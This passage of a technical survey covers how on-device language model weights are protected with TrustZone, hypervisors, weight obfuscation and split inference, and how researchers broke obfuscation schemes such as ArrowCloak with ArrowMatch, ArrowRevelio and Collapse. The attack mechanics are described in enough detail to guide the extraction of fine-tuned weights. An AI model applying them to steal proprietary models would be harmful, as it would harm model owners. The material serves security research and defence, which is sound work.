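Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM on OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system, and tested it on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small circuit board with an Arm processor, an NPU and 16 GB of memory. They ran four models with 1.1 to 8 billion weights on three sets of typical tasks: conversations, chat summaries and operating a phone's apps.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token | Decoding speed |
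|---|---|---|
| A plain TEE version that prepares everything first and has no NPU | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
| An unprotected model loaded from flash for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| An unprotected model already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two task collections, an overhead of 2.5× to 3.7× on conversations | 1.3–4.9% slower |

The gains in the first row are large partly because the plain version is so slow. The second row is the fairest measure of the delay that protection adds, since both systems give the memory back between requests. But it averages over many prompts, and the delay depends a good deal on their length. In separate tests with fixed lengths, the extra wait was 2.5–22.3% at 32 tokens, 22.2–55.3% at 128 and 10.2–15.2% at 512. With a short prompt the phone has to wait for the flash anyway, and with a long one it has to wait for the NPU.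 At 128 tokens, neither wait is long enough for the clearing and decrypting to finish without adding more delay.

The third row may be closer to what someone chatting with an assistant would experience. An app that keeps its model in memory answers a short follow-up question almost at once, while TZ-LLM may have to load several gigabytes first. The worst overhead the researchers measured was 8.5×. Keeping part of the model in secure memory shortens the wait but leaves less memory for whatever else the phone is doing. Once the answer starts, the difference in speed is at most a few per cent, which few users would notice.

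A phone's storage, memory and cooling may behave differently from the board's. The design is also less suited to "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token, because TZ-LLM loads all the weights regardless.

### Sending encrypted weights over a network

Since TZ-LLM fetches each layer's weights when their turn comes, an owner might think of sending them from a server and leaving nothing on the phone. The encrypted blocks could as well arrive over a network as from flash. The difficulty is speed. A gigabyte is 8 gigabits, so for an 8 GB model the two routes compare as follows:

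$$\frac{8\ \text{GB}}{2\ \text{GB/s}}=4\ \text{s},\qquad \frac{64\ \text{Gbit}}{0.1\ \text{Gbit/s}}=640\ \text{s}$$

Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the user would wait nearly 11 minutes for the first token. Even a gigabit connection would take 64 seconds. If the phone discarded each layer after use, it would have to download the model again for every token. At 100 megabits per second, a 100-token answer would take almost 18 hours and 800 gigabytes of data. Streaming is therefore usable only if the phone keeps the weights after the first pass, which makes it an ordinary download in which the computation starts early.

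Loading the weights piece by piece doesn't remove the need for protected memory, because the phone still has to decrypt each piece to use it. If it does so in ordinary memory, whoever controls the phone can save every piece and have a reusable copy of the model after a single pass. Using small pieces and keeping each one in memory only briefly makes copying harder, but the attacker needs to capture each piece only once. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of an AI model that Google installs on Android phones, notes that a model an app downloads directly into memory leaves no file in storage, but an attacker with full control of the phone can still capture it as the app loads it.

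When a model runs inside a TEE, delivering its weights from a server has some advantages. The owner can check a phone before sending it anything, and can stop supplying a phone that turns out to be compromised. If the phone never stores the weights, someone who later steals its storage won't get them. But the phone needs a connection whenever it loads the model, which removes one of the main reasons to run it locally. An attacker can also record the stream to decrypt later.

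Most existing systems that deliver models from a server send the whole file once and keep it on the phone. Sun and colleagues found 109 apps that contained machine-learning software but no model, and inferred that they fetched one later. Google's Firebase and Apple's Core ML, two toolkits for app developers, both support such downloads. Apple also delivers some of its own models on demand, according to Agyemang and colleagues. ASGARD comes closer to protected delivery. The first time its TEE starts, the model provider's server checks the TEE's attestation and sends the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. Before shutting down, the TEE encrypts the model with its own key and saves it in the phone's ordinary storage. It loads this saved copy on later starts, so ASGARD also downloads the model only once.

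### What the model owner has to trust

TZ-LLM is built to withstand an attacker who controls Linux, every app, the ordinary NPU driver and the other devices on the chip, and who may even have taken over another program inside the TEE. In return, the owner has to trust:

- the processor with its TrustZone filters, and the NPU;
- the secure monitor and the TEE's operating system;
- the small NPU driver;
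- the program that runs the model, an extended version of the open-source llama.cpp.

Secure boot checks that the trusted software is genuine when the phone starts. A model owner who isn't also the phone's manufacturer has little control over most of this list. The program that runs the model is a separate concern because it holds the unencrypted weights and processes whatever text the client types. A flaw that let a client read the program's memory would expose the weights without any attack on TrustZone.

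TZ-LLM excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Unlike the server TEEs described earlier, TrustZone doesn't encrypt what it writes to the memory chips, so the weights are stored there in plain form. The filter only blocks requests that go through the processor. Someone can bypass it by reading the chips directly, for instance with a cold-boot attack, which recovers what is left in memory after the power goes off. (TEE.fail, discussed later, is a physical attack on servers whose memory is encrypted.) This is a large exclusion for a phone, since the client has the device and can take it apart in private.

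The threat model also excludes side channels. The untrusted side can see how much memory each batch of weights takes up and how long each NPU job lasts, which may let an attacker work out the model's architecture. These measurements don't reveal the weights' values. Wang and colleagues know of no public report of anyone stealing a language model's weights from a device through a side channel, and they suggest that dummy loads and computations could hide the sizes and timings. Their security analysis relies on reasoning about possible attacks, which is weaker evidence than a serious attempt by outsiders to break in.

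The risk grows with the number of phones, because every customer's phone holds the same weights and an attacker who defeats the protection on one has a copy that works everywhere. The attacker can choose which phone to attack, perhaps an old one with an unpatched flaw in its secure operating system. The model's owner can support only certain phones, but a single failure among them is enough to leak the weights. A leak matters less for the models that fit on a phone today than it would for a frontier model, which is far too large for one.

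A large new program on TrustZone's secure side could also endanger the user's own data, because the secure side can read all of the phone's memory, including the untrusted side's. TZ-LLM limits this risk by giving the language-model program and the NPU driver no special privileges. If either is faulty, the TEE's operating system should still prevent it from accessing other programs' memory.

### ASGARD: a virtual machine in place of the secure side

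ASGARD, which Moon and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, protects the model from the same kind of attacker without putting it in TrustZone's secure side. It relies on a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system that can run several virtual machines on one chip. Android has one called protected KVM, or pKVM. A small trusted part of pKVM controls which pages of memory each virtual machine can access, and it limits Android itself in the same way. ASGARD runs the model in a virtual machine whose pages Android can't read.

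The hypervisor controls memory in 4-kilobyte pages that can be anywhere in memory, so the phone doesn't have to clear a continuous block. The virtual machine contains a cut-down Linux, so the NPU manufacturer's driver runs in it unchanged. This makes the design easier to adopt, because TZ-LLM needs a new driver for each type of NPU and manufacturers often keep their drivers' source code secret. The drawback is that more code can access the weights. Moon and colleagues removed everything the model didn't need, which reduced the virtual machine to 17.4 megabytes.

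The hypervisor shares the NPU by assigning it to one virtual machine at a time and resetting it at each handover, so no weights remain in it. The hypervisor also programs the chip's other devices so none can reach the protected pages. ASGARD increased the response time of MobileNetV1, a small image-recognition model, by 2.01%.

The overhead was larger for models with many operations the NPU can't perform. Each time the NPU reaches one, it sends the main processor a signal called an interrupt. Android handles these interrupts, so the processor has to leave the virtual machine and come back. For one small text-generating model, this slowed the answer by 33.88%. Moon and colleagues then reordered the work to group these operations, which reduced the exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown to 3.26%. Of the four models whose memory use they report, the largest needed about 55 megabytes, less than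 a hundredth of what Llama-3-8B takes up, so it is an open question how ASGARD would perform with a model the size of Llama-3-8B.

Leaving interrupts to Android also creates a security risk. A hostile Android could falsely signal that the NPU had finished, and the model would continue with incomplete results. If those results happened to be the right simple numbers, later operations would output their own weights, much as the input (1, 0, 0) reveals a column of the matrix in the first section. Moon and colleagues think extracting a whole model this way would be hard, and they suggest that the hypervisor could check where each signal comes from. In TZ-LLM, signals from protected jobs go directly to the TEE.

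ASGARD requires the model's owner to trust the hypervisor as well as the manufacturer's TrustZone software, because on current phones TrustZone's secure side can read the hypervisor's memory. The virtual machine starts only if the phone's manufacturer lock is intact, so users who have unlocked their phones can't run it. ASGARD's threat model excludes physical attacks and side channels, as does TZ-LLM's.

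Wang and colleagues considered a hypervisor for TZ-LLM but decided against it. When Android runs under a hypervisor, the processor has to translate each memory address twice. In their tests, this slowed ordinary apps by 2.0% on average and 9.8% at worst, for as long as the protection was on. TZ-LLM instead clears an unbroken stretch of memory, which slowed other apps by up to 6.7%, but only while the model was processing a prompt.

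Wu and colleagues, at the same institute, came to the opposite conclusion. FlexServe runs the model in TrustZone's secure side but protects its memory with the hypervisor's page-by-page control, which it switches off when no protected model is running. On their board, clearing an unbroken 8 GB took 6.44 seconds, against 0.56 seconds for the same amount in scattered pages. FlexServe produced its first token 2.44 times as fast as a TrustZone version that already had TZ-LLM's two main improvements, overlapped loading and use of the NPU. Other apps kept 97.2% of their normal speed. The double translation therefore seems worth the overhead, at least if the phone can avoid it most of the time.

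FlexServe, too, excludes physical attacks and side channels. Better hardware could reduce the exposure to physical attacks. Arm has designed a successor to these arrangements, the Confidential Compute Architecture, which encrypts the memory of protected virtual machines and shields them from TrustZone's secure side. Moon and colleagues expect that ASGARD could run on it, but no phone had such hardware when Wang and colleagues published in April 2026.

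## ArrowCloak: disguised weights on an unprotected graphics chip

TZ-LLM and ASGARD let the accelerator work on the real weights, so they must first bring it under protected control. Many computers have a GPU that can't be protected this way, and ArrowCloak is designed for them. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proposed that the TEE disguise each weight matrix before the GPU receives it. The GPU multiplies by the disguised matrix, and the TEE corrects the result.

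Researchers call this technique weight obfuscation. The weights stay secret only if nobody can reverse the disguise without the secrets in the TEE. In August and September 2026, two research groups reversed it. Their attacks work on models that the owner *fine-tuned* from a public model, meaning the owner trained the public weights further on private data.

### Why a fully random mask doesn't help

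Suppose the TEE adds a random number to every weight. If $W$ is the real matrix and $R$ is the matrix of random numbers, the GPU holds $W+R$. For an input $x$ it returns

$$x(W+R)=xW+xR$$

To get $xW$ from the GPU's result, $x(W+R)$, the TEE has to subtract $xR$. The mask $R$ would be very safe, because someone who sees only $W+R$ can't tell which part of each number is the weight. But $R$ is as large as $W$, so calculating $xR$ takes exactly as many multiplications as calculating $xW$. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, as in the small language model BERT-Base, that is 589,824 multiplications per token. A TEE that could do them fast enough wouldn't need the GPU. The TEE can't calculate $xR$ in advance either, because $x$ depends on what the client types. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such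 a mask self-defeating.

A usable mask needs a regular pattern that gives the TEE a shortcut, but an attacker may be able to find the same pattern.

### Four cheap ingredients

Zhou and colleagues found that all seven published schemes they examined disguise their matrices with one or more of four ingredients. In these papers, each column of the matrix holds the weights for one output, whereas each row did in the first section's example.

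| Ingredient | What it does to the matrix | How the TEE corrects the result | Time for the correction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Shuffles the columns | Puts the outputs back in order | 4.1 ms | TransLinkGuard |
| Scaling | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides each output by that number | 0.9 ms | TSQP |
| Sparse mask | Changes a few scattered weights | Subtracts the effect of those changes | 7.4 ms | NNSplitter |
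| Low-rank mask | Adds combinations of a few secret vectors to the columns | Multiplies the input by those vectors and subtracts | 3.1 ms with one vector | LoRO |

The times are for one 768-by-768 layer and 768 tokens, on a prototype that Zhou and colleagues built. The GPU did the multiplication in about 0.25 milliseconds, so the TEE takes longer than the GPU even with these shortcuts.

The number of secret vectors in a low-rank mask is its *rank*. With a rank of one, the TEE adds a multiple of a single vector $v$ to every column. To correct the results, it multiplies the input by $v$ once and reuses that number for all the outputs. In a 768-by-768 layer, this takes about 1,500 multiplications per token instead of 589,824.

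### Shuffled columns still point the same way

You can draw a column of weights as an arrow. The column (3, 0) is an arrow of length 3 that points to the right. Scaling it by 2 gives (6, 0), which is longer but points the same way. Moving the column to another place in the matrix doesn't change its direction either, so a scheme that only reorders and scales columns leaves the direction of every column visible.

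The directions are useful to an attacker who has something to compare them with. Wang, Dong and colleagues assume that the owner fine-tuned a public model, since training one from scratch is too expensive for most companies, and that the attacker can identify that model. They also assume that the attacker runs the software as intended, records everything outside the TEE, and collects answers from the model equivalent to less than 1% of its training data.

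Fine-tuning barely changes the direction in which each column of weights points. Wang, Dong and colleagues measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for two columns that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from the public column it came from, while the next-closest public column was 0.80 away. Their attack, ArrowMatch, recovers the original order by pairing each disguised column with the public column that points the same way. It placed at least 99.98% of columns correctly in their tests. Comparing the lengths of the paired columns gives a rough estimate of the scales, and a little training on the collected answers corrects most of the remaining error.

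ArrowMatch broke all five schemes that Wang, Dong and colleagues tested it on: SOTER, ShadowNet, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and TSQP. On average, the stolen models were 1.67 times as accurate as models built with black-box access, close to the 1.70 times that an attacker could reach with the unprotected weights. On one set of food photographs, the black-box attacker's model was right 36% of the time, while the models stolen with ArrowMatch were right 82 to 86% of the time.

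SOTER also kept a fifth of the weights inside the TEE, and TSQP also trained the model to be less like the public model it was built from. Both schemes did slightly better than the others in some tests, but TSQP can't change the weights much without making the model less accurate.

Designers had tested several such schemes against a much weaker attacker, who tries to train the disguised weights into a working model without first undoing the disguise. This attacker does worse than one who ignores the disguised weights and starts from the public model. The schemes did stop the weaker attack, but the tests did not measure how well they would resist a better one.

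### ArrowCloak's formula

To hide the directions, a scheme has to turn the arrows. ArrowCloak does so with a mask of rank one. The TEE or the owner's server first adds up the layer's own columns in secret proportions to get the mask vector $v$. Column $w_i$ then becomes

$$\bar w_i=p_i\,w_i+q_i\,v$$

where $p_i$ is a secret scale and $q_i$ is a secret mask coefficient, both different for each column. The last step is to shuffle the columns. When the GPU returns $x\cdot\bar w_i$, the TEE recovers the true output:

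$$x\cdot w_i=\frac{x\cdot\bar w_i-q_i\,(x\cdot v)}{p_i}$$

Take the input (1, 2) and a layer with two columns, (3, 0) and (0, 2). The mask vector is their sum, (3, 2).

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Real weights | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Scale and mask coefficient | 2 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| What the GPU sees | 2 × (3, 0) + 1 × (3, 2) = (9, 2) | 1 × (0, 2) + 3 × (3, 2) = (9, 8) |
| What the GPU returns | 1 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 13 | 1 × 9 + 2 × 8 = 25 |
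| What the TEE subtracts | 1 × 7 = 7 | 3 × 7 = 21 |
| After dividing by the scale | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |

The 7 is the input multiplied by the mask, 1 × 3 + 2 × 2, and the TEE needs to calculate it only once. The results, 3 and 4, are what the real weights give. With the shuffle, the GPU might hold the columns in the opposite order and return 25 and 13, which the TEE would swap back. The TEE also uses one-time masks to hide the numbers that pass between layers, because an attacker who saw a layer's true inputs and outputs could solve for its weights.

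The arrow (0, 2) points straight up, but its disguised version (9, 8) points up and to the right. ArrowMatch looks for a public column with the same direction, so it no longer finds the right one. Against ArrowCloak, the models it stole were only 1.10 times as accurate as black-box ones. For GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive fell from about 95% to 60%.

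Wang, Dong and colleagues timed ArrowCloak on a desktop computer with Intel's TEE (SGX) and an ordinary Nvidia GPU. GPT2-XL took 23.3 seconds to process one input entirely inside the TEE and 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak. An older design called Slalom, which uses the GPU in the same way but doesn't hide the weights from it, took 4.3 seconds. Across three models, ArrowCloak was on average 2.83 times as fast as the TEE alone and 46% slower than Slalom. Removing the disguise took 41% of ArrowCloak's time, while the GPU's calculations took only 16%.

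### One mask shared by every column

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) presents ArrowRevelio, an attack that breaks ArrowCloak. It works because ArrowCloak masks every column with a multiple of the same vector. Anyone who knows that vector's direction can remove the part of each column that lies along it and examine the rest, which the mask doesn't affect.

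The small example shows why this works. The direction (2, −3) is at right angles to the mask (3, 2), because 3 × 2 + 2 × (−3) = 0. Multiplying the disguised columns by it gives

$$9\times2+2\times(-3)=12,\qquad 9\times2+8\times(-3)=-6$$

Doing the same with the real columns, (3, 0) and (0, 2), gives 6 and −6. The mask has cancelled out, so the two pairs of numbers differ only by the scales, 2 and 1. An attacker with a public model whose columns were close to (3, 0) and (0, 2) could now tell which column is which and estimate the scales. In a real layer with 768 dimensions, ignoring one still leaves 767 for comparing directions.

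The attacker doesn't start out knowing the mask, but can find it easily because of how ArrowCloak builds it. The mask vector is a sum of hundreds of columns, so it is much larger than any one of them, and the disguised columns vary mostly along its direction. An attacker can estimate that direction from the disguised matrix alone, using standard linear algebra. Liu and colleagues checked the estimate on three models, and it was never off by more than 0.032 degrees. Based on their analysis, they predict that the estimate gets more accurate as matrices get wider, so a larger model would probably be easier to attack in this respect.

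Liu and colleagues tried ArrowRevelio on six combinations of model and task and recovered 99.92 to 100% of the correspondences between disguised and public columns. Three of the models were classifiers, which sort texts or pictures into categories. The reconstructed classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.59 percentage points. A reconstructed model that outlines growths in medical images matched its original about as closely. Two reconstructed image generators were less exact. In the examples shown, they preserved the main subject but changed details such as accessories and backgrounds.

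Unlike ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio works without querying the protected model or doing any training. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-Base. Its output is also closer to a reusable copy than to an ordinary imitation, because it keeps most of what the owner's private training added to the weights.

### Why a hard problem gave no protection

Wang, Dong and colleagues had also given a mathematical reason to trust ArrowCloak. *Learning with Errors*, or LWE, is a problem on which cryptographers have based several encryption methods. The solver must find the secret unknowns in a large set of equations whose answers each contain a small random error. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. The equations would be easy to solve if the answers were exact, but cryptographers believe the errors make the problem extremely hard.

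ArrowCloak's disguise can take a similar form:

$$W_{\text{public}}=W_{\text{disguised}}\,K+E$$

The attacker knows both the public weights and the disguised weights. $K$ is the secret matrix that would undo the disguise, and $E$ is the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, which serves as the errors in a learning with errors (LWE) problem. If this were a true LWE problem, finding $K$ would be computationally infeasible.

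According to Liu and colleagues, the argument runs in the wrong direction. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE requires showing that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Its designers showed only that ArrowCloak's equation can be written to look like LWE. This is much weaker, because equations without errors can also be written that way, with every error equal to zero, and they are easy to solve.

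The details don't match LWE either. LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang, Dong and colleagues multiplied each matrix by a large constant and rounded the result. But the product of the disguised weights and $K$ is then scaled by the constant twice, while the other terms are scaled once, so the two sides of the equation no longer match. LWE also requires random equations with errors that are independent of them, but in ArrowCloak the disguised matrix and the "errors" both depend on the protected weights.

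As supporting evidence, Wang, Dong and colleagues checked that the differences from fine-tuning followed a bell curve and were spread widely enough. When Liu and colleagues repeated the checks, few or none of the layers in four of the six models had the right bell curve, so the condition often fails in practice. Meeting it doesn't make a model safer from this attack either. BERT-Base passed the checks in all 73 protected layers, and ArrowRevelio still recovered its columns perfectly.

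On July 31, 2026, Chiang and colleagues, who designed a masking system called MOSAIC, published an objection to the LWE argument but no attack. A failed proof doesn't by itself break a scheme, but the attack on ArrowCloak followed within weeks.

### Changing the disguise can help the attacker

Several schemes, including ArrowCloak, change their secrets from time to time as a precaution, but Zhou and colleagues found that this can make the weights easier to recover. Each change gives the client another disguised version of the same matrix, and whatever the versions have in common must come from the weights or from a part of the disguise that stayed the same. Their attack, Collapse, compares these versions to line up the shuffled columns and separate out the low-rank masks. It uses the public model only after that, to restore the original order and estimate the scales, and finishes with some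 training on a small set of labelled examples.

Collapse covers a whole family of schemes. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four ingredients, however many times a designer repeats them, is equivalent to

$$(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $S$ is a sparse mask, $L$ a low-rank mask, $D$ the scaling and $\Pi$ the shuffle. Piling on more of the same ingredients therefore can't produce a new kind of disguise. They ran Collapse on this general form and on five published schemes, with four models of up to 1.5 billion weights:

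| Protection | Average accuracy of the stolen model |
|---|---|
| None (the attacker has the weights) | 91.1% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| LoRO | 90.6% |
| NNSplitter | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four ingredients together | 90.0% |
| Whole model in the TEE (black-box access) | 62.5% |

LoRO's designers had also started by breaking earlier schemes. Xiong, Sun and colleagues, who presented LoRO at NeurIPS in 2025, identified a statistical weakness in existing methods and proposed low-rank masks as the remedy. They reported that LoRO took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE, and that their own attack had little success against it. LoRO's row in the table shows that withstanding this attack was weak evidence that it would withstand others.

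Collapse removes low-rank masks by comparing four versions of each matrix. An owner who never changes the disguise prevents this comparison, but ArrowCloak remains vulnerable to ArrowRevelio, which needs only one version. The figures for Collapse come from single runs on tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Neither group measured how well a stolen model writes text, the main use of language models today.

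### What a better disguise costs

The most direct way to repair ArrowCloak is to use more mask vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base, whose columns have 768 numbers each. They compared the work of removing the mask with the work of running the protected layers entirely in the TEE.

| Mask vectors | Columns matched | Agreement with the real model | TEE's work, compared with no GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
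| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has two possible answers, so 48% agreement is about what guessing would give. At that point the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU, which is the same problem the fully random mask has. With 256 vectors, the TEE still does half the work, and the attacker gets a model that agrees with the original three times out of four. An attacker who trained that model further on collected answers might do better. The last column counts operations, so running times could differ.

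Other designs blend the columns with one another. GroupCover, an earlier scheme, did this within groups, which hides the columns' directions better but requires much more computation in the TEE. It also put similar columns in the same group, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker with the public model might be able to guess the groups.

Zhou and colleagues propose their own extended scheme, with a kind of blending that needs less computation. Each column that the GPU sees is a mixture of two real columns, so no column keeps its original direction. The TEE also mixes the rows and changes the input to match. When they ran Collapse against this scheme, the stolen models averaged 62.2%, about the same as with black-box access. One block of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, similar to ArrowCloak's 923.

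However, they used Collapse without adapting it to the new scheme. They acknowledge this and don't claim that the scheme is secure in general. Their caution is justified, because ArrowCloak looked just as strong in 2025, when its designers tested it against an attack made for schemes without a comparable mask.

In the prototype, the GPU's calculations took only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds. Most of the rest was spent moving data between the TEE and the GPU and removing the disguise. SLIM, which Wang, Guan and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reduces this traffic by letting disguised data pass through several disguised layers before it returns to the TEE. It blends columns repeatedly, with shuffles in between, using transformations that take little computation to undo. Wang, Guan and colleagues report speeds up to 13.80 times those of earlier obfuscation schemes and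 describe the security as robust. ArrowRevelio and Collapse are probably too recent to have been included in their tests, and neither attack would necessarily work unchanged on SLIM because its blending is different.

MOSAIC uses heavier masks and needs much more hardware. *Maverick* (2026), which describes a rival system, reports running MOSAIC on one trusted data-centre GPU and three untrusted ones because MOSAIC's masked weights occupy about 290 gigabytes. The untrusted GPUs needed 479 milliseconds for each token, which limits the system to about two tokens a second. Designers proposed weight obfuscation for phones and desktops, which have far less memory and computing power than this setup.

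### Models with no public ancestor

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and the last stage of Collapse all need the public model the owner started from. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker has the wrong one, using a target fine-tuned from GPT-2. ArrowRevelio matched every column when it used the original GPT-2 for comparison. With a separately trained model of the same architecture, it matched 0.09% of columns, and the resulting copy was right 51.83% of the time on a task with two possible answers.

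The attacks therefore apply to many commercial models but not, as they stand, to the most valuable ones. If someone steals a public model that a company has fine-tuned, the company loses only the value of the fine-tuning, because anyone can download the original model. All the weights of a frontier model trained from scratch are secret, and neither Liu and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues demonstrated an attack on a disguised model of that kind.

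Part of the disguise would probably fail anyway. ArrowRevelio finds the direction of the mask without using the public model, and Collapse can line up the columns and remove low-rank masks by comparing different versions of the disguise. An attacker could then be left with columns that are only shuffled and scaled. The attacker may not need to recover the original order, because a network gives the same answers after a shuffle if the next layer's weights are shuffled to match. The attacker would still have to find shuffles and scales that fit together across dozens of layers, with nothing to compare them to. This may be very hard, but nobody has proved that it is.

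Wang, Dong and colleagues expect ArrowCloak to remain effective when no public model is available, and they think simpler schemes might be adequate too, but they tested neither idea. Their LWE argument has gaps, and it also doesn't cover this case because the public model is one of the terms in the equation.

An owner also can't be sure that the weights of a closely related model will never become public. A client can save the disguised matrices and wait, as with encrypted weights. If the owner later releases an early version of the model with open weights, or a thief leaks one, the client may have something similar enough to compare with the saved matrices.

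## SLIP: a small secret part of the model stays on a trusted machine

ArrowCloak gives the GPU every weight in disguised form. In SLIP, a design developed by Microsoft researchers, the owner instead hands over most of the weights undisguised and withholds a small part, without which the rest produces nonsense. The client's machine does most of the arithmetic, and a trusted machine, either the owner's server or a TEE, does the remainder. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the design, and *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) gives formal definitions and proofs.

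SLIP's threat model is broader than those of the phone designs. The attacker has unlimited time with the client's machine, full administrator rights and physical access to it, but can only send queries to the trusted machine. If the trusted machine is in the owner's data centre, someone who takes the client's computer apart finds only weights that the client already had. *SecureInfer* (2025), another split design, considers an attacker with only user-level access, which is less than customers have on their own machines.

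### Withholding the largest components

To choose what to withhold, SLIP uses *singular value decomposition*, a standard method that rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple components, from the largest to the smallest:

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\sigma_3u_3v_3^{\top}+\dots$$

Each component takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, $v_j$, multiplies it by a number $\sigma_j$ and outputs the result along another direction, $u_j$. The owner withholds the first $k$ components, and the client gets the sum of the rest. A small matrix shows the effect:

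$$\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of the matrix's entries add up to 101, and the first component accounts for 100 of that, so withholding it removes about 99% of that total. For the input (1, 1), the full matrix gives (10, 1), while the client's part gives (0, 1).

Using only a few of a matrix's components takes little computation. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, 50 components take about 410,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for the full matrix.

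Squared size is only a rough guide to how much a model depends on a component. Refael and colleagues therefore measured how much removing components damaged Llama 2 7B, Phi-2 and GPT-2 Small. They used *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model's predictions leave open. In some types of layer in each model, removing fewer than ten components from one matrix raised perplexity from around 10 to the thousands.

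An attacker could try to make up for the missing part with further training. Refael and colleagues tested this on Phi-2, using a public dataset of instructions and answers. The model was easier to restore when more of it was exposed, but the attack failed against splits that gave the client 92 to 97.5% of the model.

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, tried a similar repair on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their design, developed at Samsung, also withholds the largest components, four per matrix by default. The original model scored 0.267 on their measure of how well the pictures matched their captions.

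| Examples the attacker trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.118 |
| 100 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 |

By the last score, the attacker has regained about three quarters of the score lost to the split, though Ahn and colleagues describe the result as far below the original. The attacker made only one pass through the examples, and more passes might regain more.

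The exposed components also help an attacker work out the missing ones, because the input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. In the small example, the client holds a component along the second axis, so the missing one must lie along the first, and only the number 10 is unknown. Refael and colleagues show that an attacker can always recover a single missing component, and they treat hiding two or more as enough.

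But the clue remains even if the owner withholds more components. If 50 are missing from a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, their directions must lie in the 50 dimensions at right angles to everything the client holds. Apart from rounding errors, this leaves 50 × 50 = 2,500 unknown numbers out of 16.8 million. For LoREnc's four components, it leaves 16. The attacker would still have to work these numbers out from the model's answers, across dozens of matrices at once, which may be hard. The search is much narrower than ordinary fine-tuning, though, and neither SLIP's tests nor LoREnc's include it.

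### What "safe" means

Jain and colleagues formalize the black-box yardstick by comparing two attackers. One has the exposed weights and black-box access to the full model, and the other has only black-box access. A split is *safe* if, whenever the first attacker can build a good approximation of the model in a reasonable time, the second can build one that is about as good.

The experiments test only a few kinds of retraining, so they don't show that a split meets the definition, which covers every efficient attacker. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that all large language models have a safe split. Jain and colleagues assume that the owner has found one, then prove that the messages exchanged during a computation reveal nothing further. Their proofs therefore don't show that the weights the client holds are harmless.

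### Masking the numbers in between

If the trusted machine sent each layer's input to the client, got back the product with the exposed weights, and added the contribution of the withheld weights, the client would see every layer's true input and output. After enough questions, it could solve for the withheld weights. ArrowCloak masks the numbers between layers for this reason.

SLIP prevents this with a *one-time mask*, a list of random numbers that the trusted machine adds to a layer's input and never uses again. For example, a layer might have a single output, exposed weights (2, 1), a true input of (3, 4) and a mask of (5, −2).

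| Step | Calculation |
|---|---|
| In advance, the trusted machine works out the mask's effect | 2 × 5 + 1 × (−2) = 8 |
| It adds the mask to the input | (3, 4) + (5, −2) = (8, 2) |
| The client multiplies what it receives by the exposed weights | 2 × 8 + 1 × 2 = 18 |
| The trusted machine subtracts the mask's effect | 18 − 8 = 10 |

The true input gives the same result, 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. The trusted machine then adds the withheld components' contribution, applies the layer's fixed rule and masks the result with new random numbers for the next layer.

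The client sees only (8, 2), which could have come from any input with a suitable mask. The mask hides the input perfectly only if every possible mask is equally likely, which requires a finite range of numbers. SLIP therefore works with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as in the LWE problem. The prime must be large enough that the true results never wrap.

If the trusted machine used the same mask for a second input, (1, 1), the client would receive (6, −1). Subtracting this from (8, 2) cancels the mask and leaves (2, 3), the difference between the two inputs. If the client knew one of the inputs, it could work out the other and the mask as well.

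### What the proofs cover

Jain and colleagues first consider a client that follows the protocol but records everything. Apart from the final answer, the client receives only uniformly random numbers. Anyone could generate such numbers without knowing the withheld weights, so the messages can't contain information about those weights. The proof holds however much computing power the client has. A real system would probably generate the masks with a pseudorandom generator, and they would then be only as secure as that generator.

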